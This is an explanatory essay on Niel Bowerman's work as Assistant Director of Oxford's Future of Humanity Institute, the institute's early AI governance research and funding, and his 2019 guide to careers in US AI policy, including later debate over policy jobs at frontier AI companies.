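# Niel Bowerman at the Future of Humanity Institute and his later advice on AI policy careers

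## The Future of Humanity Institute and the start of its AI governance research

Niel Bowerman is the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that gives free advice on careers meant to do a lot of good. He joined its staff in 2017 and took up his current role in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' profile *Niel Bowerman*. Before joining 80,000 Hours, he was Assistant Director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford University that studied large-scale risks to humanity. FHI was then hiring its first researchers on AI governance, the study and practice of how laws, norms and institutions shape the development and use of AI. In 2019 Bowerman published a long guide to careers in US AI policy. He may plausibly have learned some of what went into it at FHI, but checking this against the documents requires first establishing what FHI was doing while he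 was there.

### FHI and its two AI fields

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project, with money from the Oxford benefactor James Martin. Sandberg (2024), who was one of its researchers, warns that his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, is neither unbiased nor complete. In the early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they took on some work mainly to pay the bills. Sandberg is proudest of FHI's habit of picking a topic that other academics ignored, showing that someone could make progress on it, gathering people around it, and then letting the work move elsewhere.

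FHI took up technical AI safety first and AI governance second. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the book and became *Superintelligence* (2014), and FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers while he was still writing it. According to Sandberg, governance research followed because even a complete technical solution might not be enough, since developers would still have to adopt it and one in a hurry might not. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled this problem at FHI. In their model, developers are under pressure to hurry when they can trade safety for speed and the winner takes all. People in the field call this a race to the bottom on safety.

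Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who came to lead the governance work, first drafted his research agenda, *AI Governance*, in July 2017. It distinguishes AI safety, which deals with the technical questions of how people build AI, from AI governance, which deals with the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it (Dafoe, 2018). To show why governance research was needed, Dafoe described a scenario in which, a year after he was writing, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push would give it superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion or cyber-operations within 6 to 24 months. Someone would have to decide how to deploy such systems, what to tell governments, and how to keep rival firms and countries from racing, and the purpose of AI governance research is to work out answers beforehand.

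The agenda lists four routes to catastrophe: the familiar one of a machine that does not share human values, dictatorships that surveillance and lie detection make very hard to overthrow, wars between great powers, and a slow loss of values as competitors sacrifice what they care about to keep up. In 2016 FHI called much of this "AI strategy", which it explained as understanding how geopolitics, governance structures and strategic trends will affect the development of advanced AI (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017).

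### Effective altruism and Bowerman's route to FHI

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Two philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, brought its strands together in Oxford, where Ord worked at FHI. Sandberg singles out an early paper in which Ord showed that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so that a careless choice can forfeit 99 per cent of the possible good. 80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a working life, applies this kind of reasoning to the choice of a job. The movement and FHI influenced each other. Effective altruists took up existential risk, and FHI's researchers learned to prefer topics where their own work would most change what would otherwise happen.

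Bowerman came to this circle from climate science. He took a doctorate in climate physics at Oxford, was a member of Barack Obama's energy and environment policy team, and advised the Office of the President of the Maldives on climate science. According to 80,000 Hours, he planned to keep advising governments or campaign groups on climate. Then, at an Oxford event of Giving What We Can, a group that promotes giving to effective charities, he heard the case for taking a well-paid job in order to donate the salary. He considered finance for several months before deciding to work inside effective altruist organisations. He helped to set up 80,000 Hours, whose *Meet the team* page credits him with co-founding the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main support organisation. The American radio station KCRW does the same on its guest page *Niel Bowerman*, but the older profile credits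 him only with co-founding the Centre's outreach group. A profile that he wrote himself adds that he co-founded the Global Priorities Project, a policy group that FHI and the Centre later ran jointly. Sandberg describes the project as a collaboration between the two bodies but doesn't name its founders, so that claim rests on Bowerman's word. Sandberg does list Bowerman as one of seven authors on a 2014 FHI report on unprecedented technological risks, so he was writing on technology policy with FHI's researchers by then.

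### From SAIRC to GovAI

FHI's governance hiring began with a grant. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, funded 37 research teams with money from Elon Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy (*$11M AI safety research program launched*). Bostrom received $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre, the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC). *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the project summary, which argues by analogy with nuclear fission, where governments made policy after the technology existed and catastrophic risk resulted. According to the summary, safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put in place, so work on them had to start before anyone could build it. The summary also said the project would produce policies that governments and companies could enact, but the centre's researchers had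 not done so by 2018.

Kumar dates SAIRC to 2015 and Sandberg to 2016. Both dates make sense, since the award came in 2015 and the staff joined later. In December 2015, Conn (2015) shared FHI's advertisement for four postdoctoral researchers, the first of them for SAIRC. During 2016, FHI filled two SAIRC posts, with Jan Leike as a machine learning researcher and Miles Brundage as Policy Research Fellow. Brundage began work on a game-theoretic model of how openly AI developers should share their findings, and helped plan a workshop on malicious uses of AI.

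Carrick Flynn joined in the same year by a less usual route. In a statement that Sandberg prints, Bostrom recalled that Flynn arrived with a law degree from Yale and volunteered, at first for the lowest-level office tasks. By the end of the year he was Research Project Manager. With Dafoe, then an assistant professor at Yale, he set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*, the group had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. Counting volunteers, it was larger than FHI, which had about 24 people including its associates. The group's subjects included the domestic politics of AI, forecasting, the tracking of international investment and ways of keeping peace between great powers.

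FHI's leaders wrote in the same review that they meant to make AI strategy "an even stronger focus in 2017" and were recruiting an international relations specialist from a top American university, whom they did not name. This was very probably Dafoe, who fits the description and joined FHI in 2017.

The result was the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), whose formation the Future of Humanity Institute announced in an update on the last quarter of 2017, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. They planned to follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but to focus on future advanced systems. GovAI now dates its start to 2016 at Yale, evidently referring to the group that Dafoe and Flynn had started, and gives 2018 as the year it became an academic centre at Oxford. Bowerman left for 80,000 Hours at around the time of GovAI's formation in 2017, so his years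 at FHI overlap with the run-up to GovAI but hardly at all with the program itself.

### What the early research contained

In December 2016 Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn released *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, a working paper on what one should want from policy if machines were about to far surpass human intelligence. They conceded that concrete policy options would need more work. Their method is easiest to follow in the 2018 revision, which they published as *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020).

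They assume that superintelligence will arrive this century, without arguing for that or for any political position. If someone thinks that states should give economic equality some emphasis, *X*, then under the special circumstances, *Y*, that superintelligence would bring, that person should give it the emphasis *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). The function *f* might add something to *X*, or it might change which kinds of inequality are worth worrying about. They call this a "vector field" because it gives a direction of change from many different starting points rather than a single destination. They acknowledge that the approach would fail if each ideology needed its own separate answer, since *f* would then be no more than a lookup table, but they bet that some patterns hold for nearly everybody.

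One such pattern is that everyone would share the risk from superintelligence. Even a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be exposed to it, so anyone who cares about fairness has a reason to want her to share in the gains. Another is the abundance that superintelligence could bring. Bostrom and his co-authors calculate what it would take to pay every person alive $40,000 a year out of 5 per cent of world output. With 7.6 billion people, the payments come to about $304 trillion, so world output would have to reach some $6 quadrillion. That is 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on how one measures it, or about six doublings. A government that cares only slightly about the poor could then afford to be very generous, so whether it cares at all would matter much more than how much it cares.

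They also want what they call conditional stabilization. If a failure of global coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe, some actor should be able to take drastic measures in time, such as intensive global surveillance. A reader can accept the case for sharing benefits and still object to this. A legislator could have used little of what they propose in 2016.

The workshop that Brundage had helped to plan took place in Oxford in February 2017, and the resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), was far closer to practical politics. Seven of its 26 authors had FHI affiliations; others worked at OpenAI, at Cambridge and at American security think tanks. Brundage, Avin and colleagues considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, to make new ones possible,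 and to make attacks better aimed and harder to trace. Their clearest example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a message to one victim. It works better than mass fraud but takes more labour, so attackers have had to choose between reaching many people and deceiving them well. Software that tailors the messages lets them do both.

They recommended in general terms that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that researchers weigh possible misuse when choosing what to study, and that both groups borrow methods from computer security and bring more kinds of expert into the discussion. They also suggested exploring ideas such as risk assessment before publication in sensitive areas. They left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run, and they treated the race to the bottom on safety as outside their scope, although they called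 threats of that kind real and urgent.

A month later Jeffrey Ding, also at FHI, published *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), a study of China's AI policy, much of it based on Chinese texts he had translated himself. After the Chinese government published a national AI plan in 2017, many observers concluded that China was winning an AI arms race. Ding tested that claim with an index of four drivers of AI development (chips, data, research and the commercial sector). He chose a measurable proxy for each and calculated each country's share of the world total. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. China led only in data, and Ding calculated that data would have to be weighted more than four times as heavily as each of the other drivers for the two countries to score equally. He called the index a first cut and trusted the relative sizes of the scores more than the numbers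 themselves, but it still gave officials an estimate they could use or dispute.

The research became much closer to practical policy between Bostrom's paper and Ding's, but it was still not ready to use as policy. Kumar quotes Jade Leung, then a researcher at GovAI, as saying that the team lacked "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". Dafoe's agenda is also mostly a list of questions, and he warned newcomers that getting up to speed could take several months.

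### After Oxford

GovAI grew into FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. It left because Dafoe took a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's standing at the university depended on his. Sandberg blames restrictions that the Philosophy Faculty's administrators imposed, and the two explanations are compatible. FHI stayed at Oxford, where the Faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. By then, an FHI administrator had coined "the Oxford", a unit of work equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small, already approved grant into FHI's account.

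In 2026 GovAI is a think tank with offices in Washington and London and some staff in San Francisco. Its researchers work on threats to cybersecurity and biosecurity, risk management at AI companies, the economics of AI, regulation of the most advanced systems, competition between the United States and China, and military uses. The focus area closest to superintelligence, which GovAI does not list by name, is "frontier research" on questions that are still speculative. GovAI also puts much of its effort into training. Its undated advertisement *Head of US Policy* reports nearly 20,000 applications a year for a full-time fellowship that takes somewhat over 100 people. Former staff and fellows have worked in the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and the leading AI companies. At the time of the advertisement, GovAI's US policy team had six researchers, and GovAI hoped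 to expand it to dozens.

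## Bowerman's work as assistant director

Bowerman's job at FHI was mostly to support other people's research. An 80,000 Hours profile from his time there lists his duties as operations, fundraising and presenting the institute's research to the media. Operations work includes hiring, budgets, offices, grant administration and events. 80,000 Hours also credits him with helping FHI raise an additional £3 million and roughly double in size, which let it hire more researchers on catastrophic risks from AI and biology. FHI and its funders published enough figures at the time to check most of this.

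### His dates

Niel Bowerman probably joined FHI in 2015 or early 2016, though the evidence is indirect. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he answered questions for EA Outreach, a project to promote effective altruism, and explained how he was coordinating publicity for two books due out in 2015, one by MacAskill and one by the philosopher Peter Singer. By 21 April 2016 he was giving evidence in Brussels as an expert from Oxford University, and FHI counted this as its own policy work.

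His departure is easier to date. In *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours*, published in January 2024, Wiblin (2024) wrote that Bowerman had joined 80,000 Hours six years earlier, which places the 2017 date in his profile around the end of that year. FHI was still referring prospective donors to him in July 2017, in an update republished by the Future of Life Institute as *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* (2017). That request is worded almost exactly as in the previous update, so it may have been copied. FHI also named two members of staff who were leaving that quarter, and Bowerman wasn't one of them, which is better evidence that he was still there. If these dates are right, he spent about two years at FHI and left just as GovAI was starting.

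### The £3 million

The Future of Humanity Institute reported £1.4 million in newly pledged funding for 2016. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy published a recommendation for a further £1,620,452. The two sums total £3.02 million, so they are very probably the money 80,000 Hours was referring to, although it gives no breakdown.

The two sums overlap very little, if at all. The 2017 grant alone was bigger than the whole 2016 total, so FHI cannot have counted it there, and the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) recorded it as received in the first quarter of 2017. The only doubt concerns a smaller grant from Open Philanthropy, which helped FHI hire the biosecurity specialist Piers Millett. Timelines Wiki lists that grant as $115,652, made in September 2016, or about £94,000 at the exchange rate of the later grant. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the new grant "conceptually encompasses" the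 earlier one. This probably means only that one explanation covers both grants, because FHI reported receiving roughly £1.7 million, which is the sum of the two. If the £1.62 million does include the earlier grant, and FHI had already counted that money in 2016, the true total is about £2.93 million. On either reading, £3 million is a fair round figure.

It was a lot of money for FHI. According to Sandberg's figures, the institute's three main funding sources from 2005 to 2016 (the Oxford Martin School, the insurer Amlin and private donors) had given it a little over £4 million in total.

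80,000 Hours claims only that Bowerman contributed to raising the £3 million, not how much of it came in because of him. FHI named him as the person for donors to contact, so fundraising was certainly part of his job, but he shared the work. In early 2017 his colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie was leading a large grant application. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant from the biggest donor, Open Philanthropy, thought *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of risks from advanced AI to date and hoped that the money would increase Bostrom's output. He also liked FHI's researchers and its collaboration with DeepMind. He already knew the institute, having written the 2014 report on unprecedented technological risks with Bowerman, Bostrom and others. A fundraiser could help secure such a grant by preparing budgets and answering questions, but the case for it was based on the research.

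Bowerman had once faced a similar problem of attribution. After he discussed a health charity on a show with the economist Tim Harford, the charity reported several thousand pounds in extra donations, perhaps as much as £10,000. He wrote on the forum that the publicity probably caused most of the rise, but warned that this "may well be a false assumption". The £3 million is harder to attribute, because there was no similar sudden spike in donations and there is no way to tell what FHI would have raised with someone else in the post.

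### How much FHI grew

The claim that FHI roughly doubled in size is harder to confirm. FHI grew by a third in 2016 to about 24 people, including associates, so it must have started that year with about 18. In its update for the first quarter of 2017, FHI budgeted for three more hires and no further growth, which would have brought it to about 27 people, 50% more than at the start of 2016. In the second quarter it gained a temporary administrator and a web officer, but it was about to lose its administrative officer, Kathryn Mecrow, and the researcher Sebastian Farquhar.

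The figures for spending and office space also show rapid growth for a small research institute, but not a doubling. Open Philanthropy put FHI's yearly spending at around £1 million, and FHI expected to spend £1.3 million in 2017. By July it had secured 50 per cent more office space, though it planned to share this with a proposed institute for effective altruism. 80,000 Hours may have counted from an earlier date, when FHI was smaller, or left out the associates. FHI did eventually reach about 40 staff, but only in the years just before the pandemic, after Bowerman had left.

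### Which money paid for governance research

Most of the money FHI raised in these two years was for purposes other than AI governance. Of the £1.62 million from Open Philanthropy, FHI planned to put £1 million into its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million. The remaining £620,000 or so was for new junior staff in fields Open Philanthropy did not specify. FHI's annual review describes only some of the gifts and grants that made up the £1.4 million pledged in 2016. Those it describes include a share of a Leverhulme Trust grant for a new centre at Cambridge on the future of intelligence, and an offer from a donor, Luke Ding, to pay MacAskill's salary for five years. Ding also offered to pay the philosopher Hilary Greaves for four years if FHI could not find the money elsewhere. FHI had recruited MacAskill and Greaves to set up the institute for effective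 altruism.

80,000 Hours presents the new researchers on AI and biosecurity as a result of the £3 million. This fits Millett well, because Open Philanthropy gave money expressly to hire him. It does not fit SAIRC's hires, Leike and Brundage, the governance hire with the clearest source of funds, because Bostrom had won SAIRC's separate grant before Bowerman joined or at about the same time.

General fundraising could still have helped governance research indirectly, through the reserves. FHI was funded mainly by academic grants, which arrive in large, unpredictable amounts. Open Philanthropy explained that with more than a year's spending in reserve, FHI could offer someone a job without waiting to hear about a grant application. It could also promise researchers on an expiring grant that their pay would continue until the next one began. Both would have been useful in 2017, when FHI was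 trying to recruit Dafoe, an international relations specialist, from an American university. FHI also told donors that it would probably spend any further money on machine learning, technical AI safety and AI strategy. The reserves may well have made Dafoe easier to hire, though no published figure links them to his post.

Open Philanthropy also had reservations. It noted that FHI had "relatively limited experience with policy analysis and advocacy", and thought that the junior researchers worked without enough guidance from a senior figure. It also thought that extra money might bring diminishing returns, because so much of FHI's best work came from Bostrom, whose time was already paid for.

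In 2018, after Bowerman had left, Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, about eight times as much as the year before. Much of it was still unspent when the institute closed. Sandberg blames this on the Faculty of Philosophy's limited administrative capacity for hiring and its later hiring freeze.

### Operations inside a philosophy faculty

FHI's staff were university employees, so Oxford's rules affected nearly all the work that Bowerman helped to run. Sandberg writes that firing people at Oxford was "basically impossible". FHI therefore offered contracts of two or three years, which let it take a chance on unusual candidates, and extended perhaps 30 per cent of them. With so few extensions, it had to recruit constantly. Appointment panels included outside faculty members, who expected work they could recognise as academic, and FHI found it nearly impossible to arrange senior posts for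 people whose home discipline was not philosophy. This was a problem for AI governance, which needed political scientists and lawyers.

Sandberg lists relations with the Faculty first among FHI's failures. He thinks that FHI invested too little in university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would receive a message. He recommends finding friendly local people who can translate between the two cultures. He also thinks that FHI "somewhat failed" to replace its informal early structure as it grew. FHI was aware of that problem while Bowerman was there. In its review of 2016, it reported that a greater focus on operations had made the organisation run more smoothly, and in mid-2017 it was planning to streamline the operations team and divide research management into more separate units. The worst trouble came later, and in its closing statement in 2024, as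 the book chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* recounts, FHI complained of "increasing administrative headwinds" from the Faculty. Nothing connects Bowerman with that breakdown, which came to a head years after he left, but he would have known the arrangements that led to it.

Sandberg advises that operations staff need to understand what the organisation is for. He recalls that most of the really successful ones at FHI joined in the research discussions and helped to write papers. Examples include Flynn, as well as Snyder-Beattie, who was writing biosecurity papers while he led the grant application. Bowerman partly fits this description, since he co-wrote a policy report with FHI's researchers before he joined the staff and gave evidence on AI while he worked there. An assistant director at FHI could therefore have learned a good deal about AI governance without holding a research post, though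 Sandberg does not describe what Bowerman took part in.

Few accounts describe Bowerman doing this kind of work. When Bostrom paid tribute to FHI's administrators for what he called their heroic efforts, he named Andrew, Carrick and Tanya as examples, but not Bowerman. The omission proves little, as Bowerman served for only about two of FHI's nineteen years. One anecdote predates his time at FHI. In a comment under the announcement of his promotion, an acquaintance recalled the eve of a launch, either of 80,000 Hours or of Giving What We Can, when more than twenty people needed dinner. Bowerman went back and forth between a takeaway and the restaurant next door, quoting each one's price to the other, then passed them the phone so that they could settle who would charge less.

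There is even less record of his media work. FHI counted around 2,500 press mentions in 2016, including an interview in which President Obama discussed Bostrom's ideas, but it did not credit any of this coverage to Bowerman. *Superintelligence* had already made Bostrom well known. FHI ended the year planning to strengthen its communications.

### Evidence to the European Parliament

FHI credited Bowerman by name with only one piece of policy work, a contribution on the ethics of AI to a public hearing on robotics and AI. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee held the hearing in Brussels on 21 April 2016, and the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) listed it among the activities of its "policy team". According to the European Parliament's *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, the committee had a working group doing preparatory work on civil law rules for robots.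 One of its members, Mady Delvaux from Luxembourg, was drafting a report.

At the JURI Committee hearing, Bowerman urged the EU to take a broadly global view of AI, because some advances might be destabilising and some nations might adapt badly. He said the EU could "lay out frameworks which favour stability, wellbeing and economic advance". In print, his argument survives only as a short quotation in the Parliament's news item, which an American-European chamber of commerce, EACCNY, reprinted as *Rise of the robots*. The trade magazine Post & Parcel ran the same quotation the day after the hearing in *European Parliament legal committee focuses on “rise of the robots”*. The Europe Regulates Robotics Summer School's *Dr. Bertolini's presentation on the Regulation of Robotics at the JURI Committee* (2016) linked to a video of the full hearing.

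The lawyers at the hearing had narrower concerns. Pawel Kwiatkowski, from a Warsaw law firm, asked whether a robot could express intention in civil law, and Andrea Bertolini, of the Sant'Anna school in Pisa, called for a European robotics agency to set technical standards. Bowerman was talking about relations between states, which is closer to what FHI called AI strategy than to what most people would call AI ethics. But his quoted remarks are too general to draft legislation from, because they don't specify what the frameworks should contain or which advances worried him.

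The final resolution contains a counterpart to Bertolini's proposal. In it, the Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI and proposed a code of conduct for robotics engineers, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*. The committee's draft also included a warning, closer to FHI's concerns, that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and might then challenge humanity's ability to control what it had made. Parltrack lists an October 2016 amendment that would have softened this warning by putting the challenge "at some future point". Bowerman may have helped bring the idea to the committee, but others may have too. The mathematician Olle Häggström told the same hearing that new developments might come sooner than people think, and the idea was widely discussed after *Superintelligence*.

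FHI's evidence in London that spring had more visible results. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an FHI researcher, spoke to the Commons science and technology committee, and FHI submitted written evidence jointly with three other organisations (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). In their report that October, the MPs referred to his testimony and cited the written submission when they recommended a standing commission on AI. In January 2017 the British government announced that it intended to create one.

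## His guide to careers in US AI policy

In January 2019, about a year after Bowerman arrived, 80,000 Hours published a long guide to careers in US AI policy. It announced the guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it introduced Bowerman as its in-house specialist on the subject and said he might be able to help American citizens enter the field. According to 80,000 Hours, the guide drew on conversations with three senior US officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers and several outside advisers to government, as well as scientists and people at foundations. The guide uses "we" throughout, but Giving Compass, a website for donors, credits it to Bowerman.

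The online version of 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) was revised in July 2023, so some of it may have been written after 2019 and by someone other than Bowerman. Two pages preserve parts of the original. The excerpt on Giving Compass lists only DeepMind and OpenAI as leading laboratories and reports little sign that governments were engaging with speculative, long-term risks. The 2023 version also lists Anthropic, omits the remark about governments, and quotes President Biden and Senator Chuck Schumer speaking that summer about the need to deal with AI.

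The summary, which the forum announcement reproduces, changed less. "Room for hundreds of people" became "potentially room", and "a chance" of having little impact became "a significant chance". The warning about a race to the bottom on safety is in both summaries, and both versions of the guide have sections for and against the career and on who would suit it. The outline of the case therefore dates from 2019, though some details may be later.

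### The case for working in government

The argument starts from the race to the bottom on safety, which the guide treats as a coordination problem. Governments could start such a race or prevent one, so it matters who handles the issue in government. 80,000 Hours gave four reasons for Americans to seek these government jobs.

One argument in the guide was that the US government would probably be involved in advanced AI, either as a regulator or through its military and intelligence agencies. The government can tax, regulate, bring antitrust cases and make companies put government contracts first.

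The guide also argued that a single official can make a difference. Elected politicians are generalists who rely on specialists to tell them what matters and to carry out decisions. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees 80,000 Hours spoke to could give an example of their own influence, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars or moving billions to a better use. 80,000 Hours had not been able to check these stories and took them mainly as evidence that officials feel influential. The officials also said they had more often stopped an unintentionally harmful policy than brought about something remarkably good. That makes the claim that one official can matter easier to believe, since an official can block a bad idea without a grand plan.

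80,000 Hours also argued that expertise was scarce. Speakers at every national security and technology conference its staff attended complained that the government knew too little about AI. Much of the demand was probably for engineers, and the guide says only that policy specialists with technical knowledge "also seem to be in demand". The shortage has lasted, at least in Congress. In 2026, Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* described lawmakers writing rules for a technology they could not keep up with. State legislators had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year.

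Finally, a government career keeps other options open. Someone who never gets to work on AI policy could still work on biosecurity or on preventing war between great powers, or leave with career capital, meaning skills, contacts and credentials that help a person have influence later.

### Two estimates

The claim that there was room for hundreds of people rests largely on one calculation. 80,000 Hours thought it would be valuable to have at least 20 senior people who understood advanced AI, because at least that many senior offices were likely to be involved. It estimated that a typical entrant had about a 10 per cent chance of reaching a senior role, so about 200 people would have to enter the field to produce 20 senior ones.

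The result depends heavily on the 10 per cent chance. If the chance were 5 per cent, 400 people would have to enter. The calculation also assumes that every senior post is relevant, although, according to a footnote, very few political appointments have anything to do with AI. Officials hold senior posts for only part of a career, so keeping 20 of them in office at once would take more than 200 entrants. Both corrections leave room for more people but make the career less promising for each one.

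The guide does not derive the 10 per cent. The closest it comes is a simple model of promotion to the Senior Executive Service, the tier of officials just below political appointees. In the model, the average federal employee in Washington spends 6 per cent of their career in the service. Nobody spends a whole career there, so more than 6 per cent of employees must reach it. The guide's own headcounts give a lower average of about 2 per cent, based on 7,000 posts among 370,000 Washington employees. If people who win promotion stay for a third of their careers, 6 per cent of employees reach the service using the lower average and 18 per cent using the higher one. Ten per cent is a sensible guess between the two. 80,000 Hours expected its readers to beat the average, especially graduates of Yale and Harvard law schools, but it was relying on received wisdom in Washington and had collected no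 data.

The second estimate divides the discretionary federal budget, the part that Congress sets each year, by the number of officials at each level. The text gives this budget as $1.2 trillion, but the published results match only $1.7 trillion, the 2022 figure given in a footnote. Somebody evidently updated the results but left the old number in the sentence above them. If the headcounts have not changed, the last column below shows roughly the results readers saw in 2019.

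| Group | Number of people | Budget per person at $1.7 trillion | Budget per person at $1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | about $700,000 | about $520,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Senior Executive Service and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

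80,000 Hours warned of "substantial double-counting" in the figures, so an official in the third row does not control $142 million a year. The same dollar is counted under an appointee, the executive below and the employee below that, and they cannot all have complete control of it. 80,000 Hours called the figures more of an upper bound on average influence, but it also guessed that they were too high for junior people and too low for senior ones, which is hard to reconcile with an upper bound.

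Money is also a poor measure of influence over AI. Bowerman acknowledges in the guide that an agreement between countries to avoid a race might cost very little.

The budget figures support a comparison with earning to give, which Bowerman had once considered doing through finance. Competition for the best-paid jobs is fierce because everyone would like more money. Far fewer people try to influence public spending, so a person of given ability should be able to influence more dollars in government than they could earn and give away. 80,000 Hours thought this held even after allowing for officials having less freedom to spend public money than donors have to spend their own.

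### The objections it raised

80,000 Hours expected the median person who followed its advice to have little social impact. To have a large impact, someone would have to be in the right place at the right time, with the right expertise and the foresight to act well. AI would also have to bring major dangers or benefits, the coordination problem would have to be solvable but not so easy that it solved itself, and there would have to be critical junctures, when a choice sets a course that is hard to change afterwards. The guide gives no probabilities for these six conditions. If they were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all six holding would be 1 in 64. The recommendation therefore depends on the impact in the rare good case being enormous, and 80,000 Hours argues that it would be but doesn't estimate its size.

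Whether an official can influence AI policy depends partly on luck, because they have to guess years ahead which part of government will end up with authority over AI, and must already be senior when the decisions are made. 80,000 Hours suggested becoming someone whose advice people seek out, so that it matters less which office gets that authority.

Critical junctures might never come, or might be impossible to use. A footnote gives the example of the industrial revolution, which may have been such a juncture, though a clever and motivated person alive at the time would have struggled to steer it. International cooperation has a mixed record. The Montreal Protocol sharply cut the gases that damage the ozone layer, but three decades of climate talks had not stopped carbon emissions from rising.

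The guide gives only one sentence to an objection that deserved more. 80,000 Hours admitted that it did not know how much concern about AI's long-term effects would help someone make better decisions than any other talented official. Yet the guide's summary says good outcomes are more likely with more people in government who have that concern. If the concern makes no difference, other capable experts would do as much good in the 20 posts, leaving only a case for technical knowledge.

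An official could also do harm. Some kinds of government involvement might worsen the race that 80,000 Hours wants to prevent, and someone known to belong to a small community such as effective altruism could damage its reputation by behaving badly. 80,000 Hours advised readers to be honest, avoid scheming and practise keeping confidences.

### Routes in, and who should take them

The long-term goal was a senior post in the federal government or Congress, ideally a political appointment. The guide ranks seven ways to start. The top three are, in order, a policy or machine learning research job at a top AI company, a fellowship that places people in government, such as TechCongress for technology professionals, and postgraduate study of AI policy questions. The next four are think tank work, a job as a congressional staffer, a prestigious master's or law degree followed by a federal job, and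 contract work for one of the government's advanced research agencies. 80,000 Hours advised against joining the military for this purpose and against entry-level jobs in the executive branch, where promotion is slow. It also passed on advice from people with government experience to find an official who is rising fast, win their trust and become indispensable to them.

Bowerman's guide is meant for thoughtful American citizens with good judgement who get on well with people and can tolerate bureaucracy. Washington relies on conventional credentials, and he warns that the career may be wrong for anyone unwilling to wear a suit every day. Pay is lower than in business, ambitious officials may work up to 80 hours a week, and recent drug use or many close foreign friends can make a security clearance harder to get. He suggests that anyone who could get into a top-ten computer science PhD programme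 consider technical AI safety instead.

### Should a policy career start at an AI company?

Although the guide is about government careers, 80,000 Hours generally recommends a policy job at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Intel or OpenAI over a similarly senior one in Washington. At least part of that list must have been added in the revision, because Anthropic did not exist in 2019.

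The guide gives five reasons someone might work at an AI company instead of in government. In the near term, AI companies would matter more to AI than the government would. They have fewer senior people, so each has more influence. Their staff learn more about AI, spend less time on unrelated issues, and should find it fairly easy to move into government later.

These five reasons omit 80,000 Hours' judgement, elsewhere in the guide, that work inside key governments is more neglected than work at top AI companies, which is a reason to favour government work. They also don't account for the employer's own stake in policy. Governance staff at these companies help shape the rules for their own employer and its competitors, a conflict of interest that 80,000 Hours acknowledged in a footnote to a separate review, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023).

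That review's overall recommendation is "it's complicated". It still rates some safety, governance and security roles among the most useful jobs anywhere, but advises readers to avoid most others unless they have great trust in the company's leaders. In an August 2024 update, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) explained that events since the first version had made them more concerned about such jobs. They describe, for example, how OpenAI had used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. They also question whether moving from an AI company into government is easy, because employers that value independence may be wary of someone who still owns shares in an AI company, and high pay keeps some people in their jobs after they think they should leave.

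Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, now advises safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. In his open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He wrote about motivated reasoning from experience, having played down the risks for years so that he could continue work he loved. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, so he had an interest in people leaving.

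In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) gave a similar reason for moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He wrote that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would do them too much harm.

Bengio's warning about motivated reasoning applies to policy staff as well, although both men were writing about companies that build AI and policy staff do not train models. The guide's plan works only if these employees can leave for government at the right time without having adopted their employer's view of regulation.

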